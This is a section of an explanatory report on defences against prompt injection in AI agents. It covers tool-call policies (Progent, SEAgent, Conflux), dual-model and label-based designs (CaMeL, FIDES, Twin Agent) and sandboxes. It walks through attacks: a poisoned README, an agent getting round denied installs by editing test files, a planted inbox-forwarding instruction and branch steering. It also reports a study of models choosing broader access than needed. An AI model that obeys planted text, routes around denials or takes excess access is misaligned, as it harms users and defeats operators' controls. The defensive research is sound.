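One way for a company to limit its agents is to place a program between the model and its tools. The program checks every tool call before the harness carries it out. It looks at the tool, the arguments (such as a file name or an email address) and the context, which can include the user's request and what the agent has read so far. It then applies a set of rules, called a policy, to allow the call, deny it or send it to a person for approval.

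Because the check is ordinary software, its result doesn't depend on how persuasive an attacker's text is. The text can still mislead the model and start an attack, but the rules determine how far the attack gets. They help with recovery only indirectly, for instance by blocking the agent's access to backups.

### Rules for fixing a bug

Suppose a developer downloads a project from the internet and asks an agent to fix a bug in how it reads dates. The agent has to read the code, change it and run the tests. A reasonable policy might look like this, with the check applying the first row that fits:

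| Tool | Arguments | Context | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Inside the project folder | Any | Allow |
| Edit a file | The agent's own settings or instruction files | Any | Deny |
| Edit a file | Any other file in the project folder | Any | Allow |
| Run the tests | The usual test command, with nothing added | Any | Allow |
| Install a package | Exact name and version on the company's approved list | Any | Allow |
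| Install a package | Any other package | The developer named it in the request | Ask |
| Anything else | Any | Any | Deny |

Now suppose the project's README file, which explains how to use the project, falsely lists a package containing malware as a requirement for the tests.

1. The agent asks to read the README. The file is in the project folder, so the check allows the call, and the false claim enters the model's input.
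2. The model believes the claim and asks to install the package. The package isn't on the approved list and the developer never mentioned it, so the check denies the call and the harness tells the model why.
3. The model tries to fetch the package with a shell command instead. No row covers the shell, so the last row denies this too.
4. The model adds the download to one of the project's test files and runs the tests. The policy allows both calls, and the malware runs.

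The policy fails at step four because an agent that is allowed to both edit and run code can run anything. If the attacker wrote the project, the malicious code could be in the tests from the start, and the agent would run it without the model making any mistake. Denying edits to test files would hinder ordinary bug fixes, which often include a new test, and would not stop malicious code that is already there. It would be better to run the tests in a sandbox with no network connection and nothing worth stealing.

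The same policy would have stopped the attack from the Downloads folder, in which Codex changed its own settings and installed a package, but partly by denying access to the shell, which coding agents use for much of their work. If a policy permits some shell commands, its rules are checked against text that the shell may rewrite before running it. Adversa AI used this rewriting to get past the filters of ten coding agents.

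### Progent: a policy that changes during the task

Few users would write a table like this for every request. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a framework in which a language model writes the policy and ordinary software enforces it. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions such as a number being below a limit or an address matching a pattern. Forbidding rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. After blocking a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message that gives the reason and tells the model to try something else.

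In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's account on the chat service Slack, so the agent needs permission to read more mail, look up the user's Slack name and post. Once the agent has the name, the policy can narrow to allow posts only to that account. But one of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model that writes the policy treats this instruction as part of the task, it will propose permission to send email.

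Before a new policy takes effect, Progent checks whether it allows any tool call that the old policy does not. It does this with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If no such call exists, the new policy counts as a narrowing and takes effect automatically. Otherwise someone has to approve it, so an attacker can't get the agent more access unnoticed.

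The solver can't distinguish a justified expansion of permissions from a malicious one. Alice's email and the stranger's instruction both led to requests for new permissions, but the agent needed only those prompted by Alice's email to do its job. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile text in a tool result may cause Progent's updates to loosen the rules. The approval step prevents this only if the approver refuses the malicious requests. Only 6% of policy updates in the tests were expansions, so the approver would have few requests to review.

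Progent cut the rate of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. In both tests, it automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to simulate a careless user. On AgentDojo, keeping the first policy unchanged gave a rate of 2.5%, and refusing all expansions did slightly better than approving them all. Manual review brought the rate to 0%, but the researchers assumed that the reviewer would recognise and reject a malicious address.

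Shi and colleagues report that Progent caused little loss of useful work, although agents did better on ordinary tasks when the policy could expand than when it stayed fixed. The large drop in attacks is partly due to the choice of GPT-4o, an older model that is easy to fool. With Claude Sonnet 4 running the agent, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

The researchers also helped Progent on AgentDojo by writing a general rule that allowed harmless read-only tools and by leaving out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different, legitimate hotel. They left these out because a permission rule can't prevent a bad choice among permitted options. They also tried three kinds of adaptive attack, including text aimed at the policy-writing model, and the attacks' success rate rose only slightly. That is encouraging, but other defences with near-perfect results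 in their developers' tests have failed once outsiders attacked them.

Most of the remaining failures on Agent Security Bench involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of real tools. This is a serious gap for anyone who installs add-ons. The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, both of which Progent treats as trustworthy. A hostile MCP server could therefore use its tool descriptions to influence that policy, and there is no earlier policy to compare it with.

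Users can add Progent to an existing agent without changing its code by routing the agent's traffic through a separate program. Progent then doesn't cover tools built into the agent, which in a coding agent usually include the shell and file editor. Developers can cover those tools too by adding Progent to the agent's code.

### SEAgent: rules about chains of events

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent as a form of mandatory access control, in which whoever runs the system sets rules that the agents can't change. The paper defines privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum that the user's request requires. Nobody has a list of those minimum actions in advance, so SEAgent checks whether the events that led to a call form a suspicious chain.

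During each round of work, SEAgent builds a graph of the user, agents, tools and databases, with an arrow wherever information passes from one to another. Each tool has fixed labels that record whether it reads, writes or executes, how much harm it could do, and whether its results may contain unchecked outside text or personal data. A rule specifies a path through the graph, the labels along it, and the decision to apply when both match. One of the four rules in the tests blocks a sensitive write or execute action if unchecked outside text has already reached the agent. Another blocks the agent from sending email after it has read highly sensitive personal data.

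This approach also covers confused deputies among cooperating agents. Suppose a text message tells a phone's messaging agent to have the settings agent uninstall an app. The settings agent is allowed to uninstall apps, so checking its permissions alone wouldn't reveal a problem. SEAgent's graph shows the path from the message through both agents to the uninstall tool, so a rule can block the call.

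No attack succeeded against SEAgent in tests on InjecAgent and AgentDojo. Without protection, 39.1% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, and between 7% and 80% on InjecAgent, depending on the type of attack. There is much less evidence on confused deputies. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for them and worked through one case, in which an unverified web-browsing agent asks another agent to unlock the front door. Their larger tests with several agents measured speed and task success with the security rules switched off.

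Ji and colleagues used a different benchmark, API-Bank, to measure how much harmless work SEAgent prevents. It raised no false alarms on tasks with one or two tools and blocked about 5% of harmless tasks with three or more. Agents protected by SEAgent chose the right tools and arguments about as often as unprotected agents. In a separate test with SEAgent's memory component on, average accuracy fell from 73% to 68%. Ji and colleagues call this drop modest, but accuracy on two-tool tasks fell from 74% to 50%.

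SEAgent needs a memory component because it erases both the agent's context and the graph after each round. If it erased only the graph, an instruction planted in one round could affect the next without leaving a trace. A second model selects the earlier entries that the next request needs, and SEAgent restores them with a record of where they came from.

The perfect defence and the low false-alarm rate come from different sets of tasks, so they don't show that SEAgent can achieve both at once. A rule that blocks sensitive actions after the agent reads outside text would probably block the request from the user who wants Alice's tasks done, and might stop the bug fix when the agent opens the downloaded code. Both false alarms on API-Bank came after the agent consulted Wikipedia. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so this would give attackers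 a way in.

SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches, so its owner has to anticipate every dangerous path. Progent blocks such calls, including harmless ones that nobody thought to permit. SEAgent also assumes that tools are trustworthy, so its threat model excludes the malicious add-ons on ClawHub.

### Conflux: permission from everyone who had an influence

Progent needs a policy for each task, and SEAgent needs labels for each tool. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) instead proposes using the permissions an organisation has already given its staff. An agent may take an action only if everyone whose information influenced it has permission to take that action themselves.

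An agent may take an action only if everyone who influenced the action is allowed to take it. Suppose Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with the status given in Ben's report. Both of them influence the update, so the agent may make it only if Ava and Ben are both allowed to change the record. Involving another person can remove permissions but never add any, so a stranger who plants an instruction can't get the agent to do anything that the stranger has no right to do.

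Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove this mathematically under five assumptions, including that every action goes through the check. The hardest assumption to meet is that there is an accurate record of everyone who influenced the model. If Ava copies a stranger's text into her own document and the record lists only her as its author, the check misses the stranger's influence. The check also misses an attacker who controls a mail gateway and holds back one of two conflicting messages, because the attacker influences the agent without writing anything.

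The proof doesn't cover sending messages. It also applies only to kinds of action, so it doesn't guarantee that an action's recipient or amount is safe. An attacker might still be able to steal data through an agent that satisfies the rule.

The order in which an agent reads documents also affects which actions it may take. Suppose a task has two steps. Only Ava may take the first, which uses her document, and only Ben may take the second, which uses his. An agent that reads both documents first can take neither step. It can finish the task if it reads Ava's document, takes the first step, and then handles Ben's document in a separate process that Ava's document hasn't influenced. If a single action needs both documents, changing the order doesn't help.

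Conflux has no measured attack rate against a working agent. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt ran it on AgentDojo, but only on tasks that read information, so there was no harmful action to block. They also compared three versions of the rule, without a language model, on 351 artificial cases, including 208 tasks that an agent could complete safely and 48 that were open to attack. Checking only the requester's permissions left all 48 open to attack. Counting everyone who might have written the information protected all 48 but denied 35 of the 208 safe tasks, or 17%. With a verified record of who actually contributed, the rule protected all 48 and denied none of the safe tasks. The test uses Conflux's own definition of an attack, so it mainly shows how much useful work an organisation loses if it keeps poor records.

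Conflux seems best suited to work inside a company, where the people involved have accounts and known permissions. It would work poorly for the bug fix, because the stranger who wrote the project has no rights on the developer's computer. Once the agent had read the code, Conflux would deny every edit and test. To allow them, the computer's owner would have to grant outsiders some rights, perhaps only inside a sandbox.

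| Framework | Test | Attacks that succeed without it | Attacks that succeed with it | Loss of useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | Little reported |
| Progent | Agent Security Bench | 70.3% | 3.9% | Little reported |
| SEAgent | AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0% | Measured only on API-Bank: up to 5% of harmless tasks blocked |
| SEAgent | InjecAgent | 7% to 80%, by type of attack | 0% | As above |
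| Conflux | Artificial cases, no model | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 0 to 35 of 208 safe tasks denied, depending on records |

None of the three papers reports results for coding tasks. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to OpenHands, a coding agent, but tested it on AgentDojo's office, banking and travel tasks. Ji and colleagues left out the software tasks in their benchmark for groups of agents because the connections between the agents were too complex.

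### Agents that choose more access than they need

Strict rules would matter less if models chose the narrowest tool for each job on their own. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 11 models and 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three narrow-access tools and three broad-access tools, any of which could do the job. To answer a question about a meeting, for instance, a model might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that can also open the user's email and files. The narrow tools returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a failed connection. The study counted how often a model used a broad tool within five turns while it still had a narrow one left to try.

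Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool straight away in only 5 tasks, but in 13 after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two.

No attacker was involved, so these rates measure agents' carelessness with access, and that carelessness makes a later attack more damaging. The rates may also indicate how agents react to permission rules. A denied call looks much like a failed one to a model, so a model that responds to failure by looking for a more powerful tool might find the gaps in a policy, as in steps three and four of the bug fix. This is only a guess, because Yang and colleagues tested errors, not denials.

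Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce how often they chose broad tools unnecessarily. One such method cut Ministral-8B's harmfulness score from 67.4% to 10.5%, but the share of tasks in which it chose broad tools unnecessarily fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the same training raised that share from 50.4% to 60.7%.

Yang and colleagues then tried instructing models to prefer narrow tools and retry them before moving to broader ones. This lowered the rate, but the effect weakened after a few errors. Retraining worked better. They showed models examples of careful choices, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with narrow tools and penalised them for moving to broad ones too early. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and a small reasoning model reached 18.9%. The retrained models kept at least 95% of their scores on tests of general knowledge,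 mathematics and tool use.

A model that still takes unnecessary access in a quarter of tasks can't replace a permission rule. The tests also contained no task that needed a broad tool, so they can't show whether retraining made the models avoid such tools even when they're necessary.

### Why policies are hard to write

Unlike a phone app, an agent has no developer who can list its permissions in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues describe two ways to handle a new request from the user. The system can erase the agent's context and write a new policy, which is safe but discards what the agent has learned, or it can update the policy while an outsider's text is still in the model's input. The researchers want policy languages that let software calculate how a new rule changes the agent's total access. Progent's solver does part of this by calculating whether access has grown, but a person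 still has to decide whether the task justifies the growth.

Users are badly placed to decide exactly which files, packages and addresses an agent needs, because working that out is part of the task. A vague request such as "tidy up my project" also gives a policy-writing model little information, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous requests can produce policies that are too broad.

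A company can take some of the burden off users with fixed rules that apply to every task. Progent supports such rules in layers, and neither a user nor a model that writes policies can override a prohibition from a higher layer. Security staff can forbid an agent to delete backups or change its own settings without knowing what it is working on. These rules are probably the most useful part of a policy against ransomware, because hardly any ordinary task needs the actions they forbid. Conflux reduces the burden further by reusing existing permissions, including any that give staff too much access.

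Permitted actions can also combine into forbidden ones, as when an agent reads customer files and then sends them out of the company. SEAgent's path rules are a good defense against combinations that someone has foreseen, though they also block some legitimate work. They can't help when a single permitted action is itself harmful. An agent fixing a bug needs permission to edit the code, and a rule about tools and file names can't distinguish a repair from a backdoor, so someone has to review the code itself.

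Agents that operate a screen pose a different problem because their tool calls are clicks and keystrokes. A click at the same position might open a document in one window and confirm a payment in another, so a rule about clicks is nearly useless. Shi and colleagues say Progent can't handle such agents yet and suggest limiting them to the part of the screen that shows a permitted program. This would keep an agent out of other programs but wouldn't control what it does within the permitted one.

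Christodorescu and colleagues describe a more promising approach called ceLLMate, which checks the messages a browser sends to websites. A purchase or a comment has to reach the website as a message with a definite meaning, whatever the agent clicks, so a rule can allow or block it. The website's developers have to explain what their messages do, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to derive the rules from a user's request. CaMeL and FIDES, which the next section covers, have the agent write its plan as code that ordinary software can check, but they need tools whose actions have clear meanings. An agent that deletes files through a desktop program may not send any web messages, so the operating system has to enforce the limit there.

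## Keeping untrusted text away from the power to act

Progent and SEAgent check a model's requested tool calls against rules. The model still reads untrusted text before it decides what to request, so an attacker can influence any call the rules permit. Other designs are built on the assumption that someone will eventually fool the model, so they separate reading untrusted text from choosing actions.

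### Three kinds of access that are dangerous together

A common rule of thumb is that an agent should not combine untrusted input, private data and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker needs all three to steal data through an agent, because the untrusted input carries the attacker's instructions and the outside connection lets the data leave. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. For instance, an agent that reads web pages and emails summaries is much safer if it can't open the user's files.

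The rule covers only theft, so following it doesn't stop an attacker from encrypting or deleting files. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues propose a broader principle in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025): once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so they describe six designs that each give up some flexibility.

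In the most restrictive design, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. For example, a customer-service agent can send a link to the customer's last order, but a malicious order record can't affect the model because it never reads the record. Another design turns the customer's request into a database query and then removes the request from the model's input, which makes it harder to talk a sales chatbot into a discount.

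A looser design lets the model see the results of its tool calls, but only after it has committed to a full list of those calls. If a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to his boss, the model plans to read the calendar and send one email. An attacker who plants instructions in a calendar entry can't add another step, but can change the content of the email.

Developers can also divide the reading into small isolated jobs. Suppose an agent must find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and may answer only whether it is an invoice. Instructions hidden in a malicious file can cause that file to be sent to accounts, which its author could also achieve with a fake invoice, but they can't cause any other file to be sent to a stranger.

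### One model reads and another acts

The remaining two designs build on the dual-model pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model has the tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools.

The two models must work together without passing instructions from one to the other. If the agent needs an email address from a document, the quarantined model finds it, and ordinary software stores it under a name such as ADDRESS. The privileged model receives only the name. It outputs a request to send a message to ADDRESS, and the software fills in the real address when it makes the tool call.

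An attacker who fools the quarantined model therefore can't make the agent use a different tool, but can still supply a false address, and the agent would send the message there. To counter this, CaMeL and FIDES record where each value came from.

### How CaMeL and FIDES handle a request

Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose Nora asks her agent to summarise the latest emails about a project and send the summary to her manager, Priya, whose address she gives.

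1. The privileged model reads Nora's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the emails, has the quarantined model summarise them and sends the summary to Priya. The privileged model hasn't seen any of the emails.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it.
3. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the interpreter stores it with a label based on the emails it came from.
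4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that checks the tool, the arguments and their labels, and then allows or denies the call.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft research system that chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. FIDES hides only the parts of a tool's result that are less trusted than what the acting model has already read. The model might see an email's date and verified sender, but only a placeholder for the body. It can pass the placeholder to a tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about the hidden text. It can also read the text itself, but FIDES then treats the conversation as untrusted and blocks consequential actions that follow from it.

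Some tasks require the acting model to learn something from the hidden text. If Nora wants a calendar entry only when one of the emails asks for a meeting, the model has to know whether one does. FIDES can limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, and a company may decide that an answer this short is safe to act on. An attacker could still cause a false yes and choose the details of the meeting. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests.

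### The label rule

In FIDES, a label can be written as (t, R), where t is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and R is the set of people who may read the value. When the agent combines two values, it also combines their labels:

(t₁, R₁) ⊔ (t₂, R₂) = (t₁ ⊔ t₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

Here t₁ ⊔ t₂ is T only if both values are trusted, and R₁ ∩ R₂ contains only the people who may read both. The model's decision to call a tool also has a label, which combines the labels of everything the model had read by then.

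FIDES can then apply two checks before a tool call:

- **Trust:** t = T for the decision to make the call and for every argument.
- **Readers:** D ⊆ R for every argument that the call sends out, where D is the set of people who will receive it.

A company can relax the trust check for a particular argument, such as the body of a message. Nora's request needs this exception. Suppose the agent finds one email from her colleague Omar, whose mail the company trusts, and one from an outside supplier.

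| Value | Trust | People who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Omar's email | T | Nora, Omar, Priya |
| Supplier's email | U | Nora, Priya, the supplier |
| Summary of both | U | Nora, Priya |
| Priya's address, from Nora's request | T | Nora, Priya |
| Decision to send the summary | T | Nora, Priya |

The decision and the address are trusted, and Priya may read the summary, so FIDES sends it. Suppose the supplier's email tells the agent to forward Nora's mail to a stranger. The acting model normally doesn't see this instruction. If it opens the email and obeys, its decision is labeled U and fails the trust check. The call also fails the readers check, because the stranger isn't allowed to read Nora's mail.

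The same rule can block a legitimate request. If Omar had written to Nora alone, only Nora could read the combined summary, and the agent would refuse to send it to Priya. Costa and colleagues note that a company could skip the readers check when everything that led to a call is trusted, since the user presumably meant to share the data. That exception wouldn't help Nora, because the supplier's email makes the summary untrusted.

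### How much useful work remains

CaMeL's developers reported a fairly small loss of useful work. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites their finding that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. No attack of the kinds CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the unprotected agent.

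Other researchers found larger drops in task completion. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two newer models, and CaMeL's policies cut the share of completed tasks to 37.5% with both. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL completed half as many tasks as an unprotected agent when both used Gemini 2.5 Flash. To save computing time, they gave CaMeL's privileged model three attempts at a task instead of ten, which explains a few percentage points of the difference.

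With GPT-4o, FIDES also completed far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. With AgentDojo's four task groups weighted equally, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES with its checks on completed 50%. Costa and colleagues call the loss modest, which fits better with their results for the stronger o1 model. With o1 and the checks switched off, FIDES completed only 6.3% fewer tasks than an ordinary agent.

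| Design | Source of figures | Model and tasks | Completed without protection | Completed with protection | Successful attacks with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Its developers, cited by Narisetty and colleagues | o3, AgentDojo | 84% | 77% | None of the kinds covered |
| CaMeL | Garby and colleagues | GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5, banking only | 67% and 71% (policies off) | 37.5% with each | 0 of 588 completed runs |
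| CaMeL | Hu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AgentDojo | 62% | 31% | 0% |
| FIDES | Costa and colleagues | GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 84% | 50% | 0 |

Costa and colleagues don't measure FIDES's running cost, but they acknowledge that questions to the quarantined model add time and tokens.

Many of the lost tasks require the agent to act on untrusted text. In the banking group, for example, several users ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. About 43% of the banking and Slack tasks require the model to see outside data before it can choose its actions, compared with 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks. A company could therefore lose very little or nearly half of an agent's usefulness, depending on what it uses the agent for. Some other failures happened because GPT-4o confused the names of hidden values. A better model can avoid those failures. FIDES completed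 68% of the travel tasks with o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

The zeros in the last column also make the label checks look more important than they were in these tests. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack, the attack needed a tool or file that a plan for the user's task would never include, so fixing the plan in advance was normally enough to stop it. With CaMeL's policies switched off, only 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded. On these tasks, the policies stopped few attacks and prevented nearly half of the useful work. But the attacks were ready-made, and an attacker who knew the plan and targeted the values in it would probably do better.

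Two of those five successes show that a fixed plan can still leave the choice of tools to an attacker. The user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that read each instruction and called whichever tool it specified, so an attacker who controlled the file could decide which tools the program called.

FIDES stopped every attack with its checks on. With them off, 21 attacks succeeded, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent. Adding the same checks to an ordinary agent also stopped every attack, but that agent completed only 42% of the tasks, so hiding untrusted text mainly helped FIDES complete more tasks under the checks.

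CaMeL can waste work when it reaches a forbidden call late in a task. Suppose a security agent investigates an alert and then tries to disconnect an important machine, which requires approval that the plan never requested. CaMeL detects the problem only at that last step. A method from Nikolaou and colleagues checks the whole program before it runs and shows the privileged model which path breaks the rule, so the model can add the missing step. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

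### What the guarantee leaves out

These designs prevent outside text from choosing tools freely or supplying a value that the policy requires to be trusted, but they don't make the agent's output true. The supplier's email could still cause the quarantined model to leave out a missed deadline, or to tell Priya that she must pay a bill today. The agent would then send the right person a summary containing the attacker's message. A company could require the message body to be trusted as well, but then the agent couldn't summarise outside email.

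Labels also help little when the user lets an untrusted document decide what the agent does. Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent whose label rules come with a computer-checked proof. Its plans can approve certain untrusted values for sensitive actions, but the agent has to write these approvals before it reads any outside data. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to a file that the attacker had changed. The label correctly shows that the file is untrusted but can't show whether the bill is genuine. CaMeL's developers reported a successful attack of the same kind and put it outside their threat model.

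Other gaps come from how the software tracks labels. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL updates a variable's label only if the program changes the variable. If a secret determines whether the change happens, the unchanged variable can reveal the secret while still labeled public. CaMeL also retries after a policy blocks a call, and each block can leak a yes-or-no answer about private data. FIDES deliberately allows a similar leak, in which an observer may learn something from which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues accepted this because a stricter rule would forbid nearly all outside communication after the agent had read a secret.

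An attacker can also influence which part of a fixed plan the agent follows. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the dual-model pattern for agents that operate a screen. The privileged model can't see the screen, so it has to plan for many situations in advance. Its plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The resulting agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

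Such a plan may include an instruction to close any cookie notice. An attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, so the quarantined model reports one and the agent, following its plan exactly, clicks the advertisement and ends up on the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They propose checking the page's code or asking another model to confirm what is on the screen, but they also designed attacks against both checks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, leaves branch steering and the gap in CaMeL's label tracking unsolved.

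All these guarantees depend on correct labels. FIDES assumes that the user's messages, the agent's settings and the descriptions of its tools are trustworthy, so it does not protect against a poisoned tool description. It also would not protect against the AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder if the harness loaded that file as trusted instructions. Narisetty and colleagues add that a user may paste a stranger's text into a request, which gives the text the user's level of trust. They also report that FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

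Labels also don't solve the problem in the previous section's bug-fix example, where the agent has to run a downloaded project's tests. A strict trust check would block the tests, and an exception for them would let any hidden malware run.

### The adaptive evaluation of June 2026

Adaptive attacks have defeated many defences based on training and filters. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested whether such attacks could also defeat defences that enforce rules outside the model. They attacked only Progent, not CaMeL or FIDES.

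A test of Progent on part of AgentDojo used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and was run three times. Without Progent, 25.8% of ordinary attacks succeeded. With it, 4.2% did, and an attack designed to mislead Progent's policy-writing model succeeded 2.6% of the time. Progent also reduced the share of completed tasks from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

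The adaptive attack did worse than the ordinary one, which may reflect a weakness in the attack more than the strength of Progent. Narisetty and colleagues think that making the text look harmless to the policy-writing model also made it less persuasive to the agent. None of the attacks on office tasks succeeded even without Progent, so the comparison depends on the banking and Slack tasks. The work has not been peer reviewed, and its authors are from LaunchSafe, which builds this type of security tool.

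The result is still mildly encouraging, but Narisetty and colleagues did not test an attack that uses only permitted actions, so their results don't show how well CaMeL or FIDES would resist one.

### Twin Agent: passing short hints

Fixing bugs is difficult for an agent that must plan everything in advance, because each test result may change what it should do next. Twin Agent, which Hu and colleagues introduced in July 2026, separates reading from acting but lets a small amount of text pass between the two. Its Explore Agent reads the untrusted text and can't take privileged actions. A separate Safe Agent acts without ever seeing the untrusted text directly.

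The Explore Agent can follow what the Safe Agent has done so far. At each step it may send a hint about what to do next, limited to 100 or 200 characters depending on the task. The hint only has to cover what the Safe Agent is missing, not everything the Explore Agent has read. A filter checks each hint for signs of prompt injection, and the Safe Agent's instructions warn it that hints are untrusted. The design depends on the assumption that a strong model is hard to fool with such a short message.

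On AgentDojo, Twin Agent completed 62.9% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, about the same as an unprotected agent and twice as many as CaMeL. On the Slack tasks, however, completion fell from 90.5% to 66.7%. Ordinary attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, down from 41.5%.

Hu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on 232 software bugs after adding malicious instructions to the bug reports. The unprotected agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs but followed the attacker's instructions in 97% of cases. Twin Agent fixed 62.5% and never followed the instructions. A version with no communication between the two agents fixed no bugs, because the acting agent couldn't learn what the bug was. That result is weak evidence of how CaMeL or FIDES would perform, since they can pass hidden values between the models.

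The bug test treated only the reports as untrusted. The Safe Agent could read the project's files and run commands, so the test doesn't show that it is protected against malicious code or instructions in the project itself. A 100-character hint is also long enough to name a malicious package.

Twin Agent costs about twice as much to run as an ordinary agent at the hint limit used for the bug test, and it has no formal guarantee. Raising the limit made it more useful but also easier to attack. In an adaptive test, the attackers fully controlled the Explore Agent's hints, and the Safe Agent eventually carried out the harmful action in 11 of 232 cases, or 4.7%. When Hu and colleagues ran those 11 cases five more times each, none of the attacks succeeded, so the successes seem to depend partly on chance. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would need 15 attempts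 for a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

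## Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox limits what malware can reach once it is running. This matters when an agent runs a downloaded project's tests, which may contain malware, because the designs in the previous section can't make that safe. A sandbox doesn't stop an attack from starting or recover files that the malware has already encrypted or stolen.

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that browsers run scripts from many sources in sandboxes with fixed rules, while agents have no equally dependable way to contain the instructions they read. But the commands an agent runs are ordinary programs, so the operating system can confine them like any others.

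### Limits on files, processes and network destinations

File limits set which folders a program can read and which it can change. A coding agent normally needs to write only to its project folder and a temporary folder. The limits also apply to every program that a command starts, so malware in an installed package can't get around them by launching a second program.

Process limits stop a program from controlling other programs and from making certain requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system that handles files, memory and connections. They can also cap the resources a program uses. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that refuses to start processes beyond a set number and ends a program that asks for too much memory. Such caps keep malware from exhausting the machine's resources, but they do little to stop ransomware from encrypting files, because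 encryption needs few resources.

Egress control restricts the outside addresses a program may contact. The sandbox usually blocks all direct connections and sends permitted traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list. Blocking direct connections is essential because many tools find the proxy through a setting that the model can read and remove, as *Arctic-SWE* (2026) warns. A sandbox that relies on this setting alone is easy to bypass.

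*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends listing permitted websites by name rather than by IP address, because the address behind a name often changes. An attacker can also exploit this by pointing a permitted name at a different machine. Sandlock looks up each name once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps using that result.

File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code explains that without network limits, a compromised agent could send out a user's keys for logging in to other machines. It could also tamper with other parts of the system to get network access if there were no file limits.

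### What malware shares with the host

An operating-system sandbox runs a program directly on the user's system, and the kernel blocks certain requests the program makes. A container gives the program its own set of files and its own view of running processes, but it normally shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine runs a second operating system with its own kernel. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly.

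The start-up times below come from Wang and Zheng. They benchmarked only Sandlock and Docker on their own workstation, so the other times are rougher. Wang works for the company that develops Sandlock.

| Type of isolation | What it shares with the host | What malware has to defeat to get out | Approximate start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Kernel, permitted files | The sandbox's rules or the kernel | 6 ms for Sandlock, 30 ms for older tools |
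| Docker container | Kernel, shared folders | The container software or the kernel | 300 ms |
| Container with gVisor, which handles most kernel requests itself | Kernel (less directly), shared folders | gVisor, then the kernel's remaining defences | 200 ms |
| Firecracker microVM | Hardware, shared folders | The program that runs the virtual machine | 100 ms |

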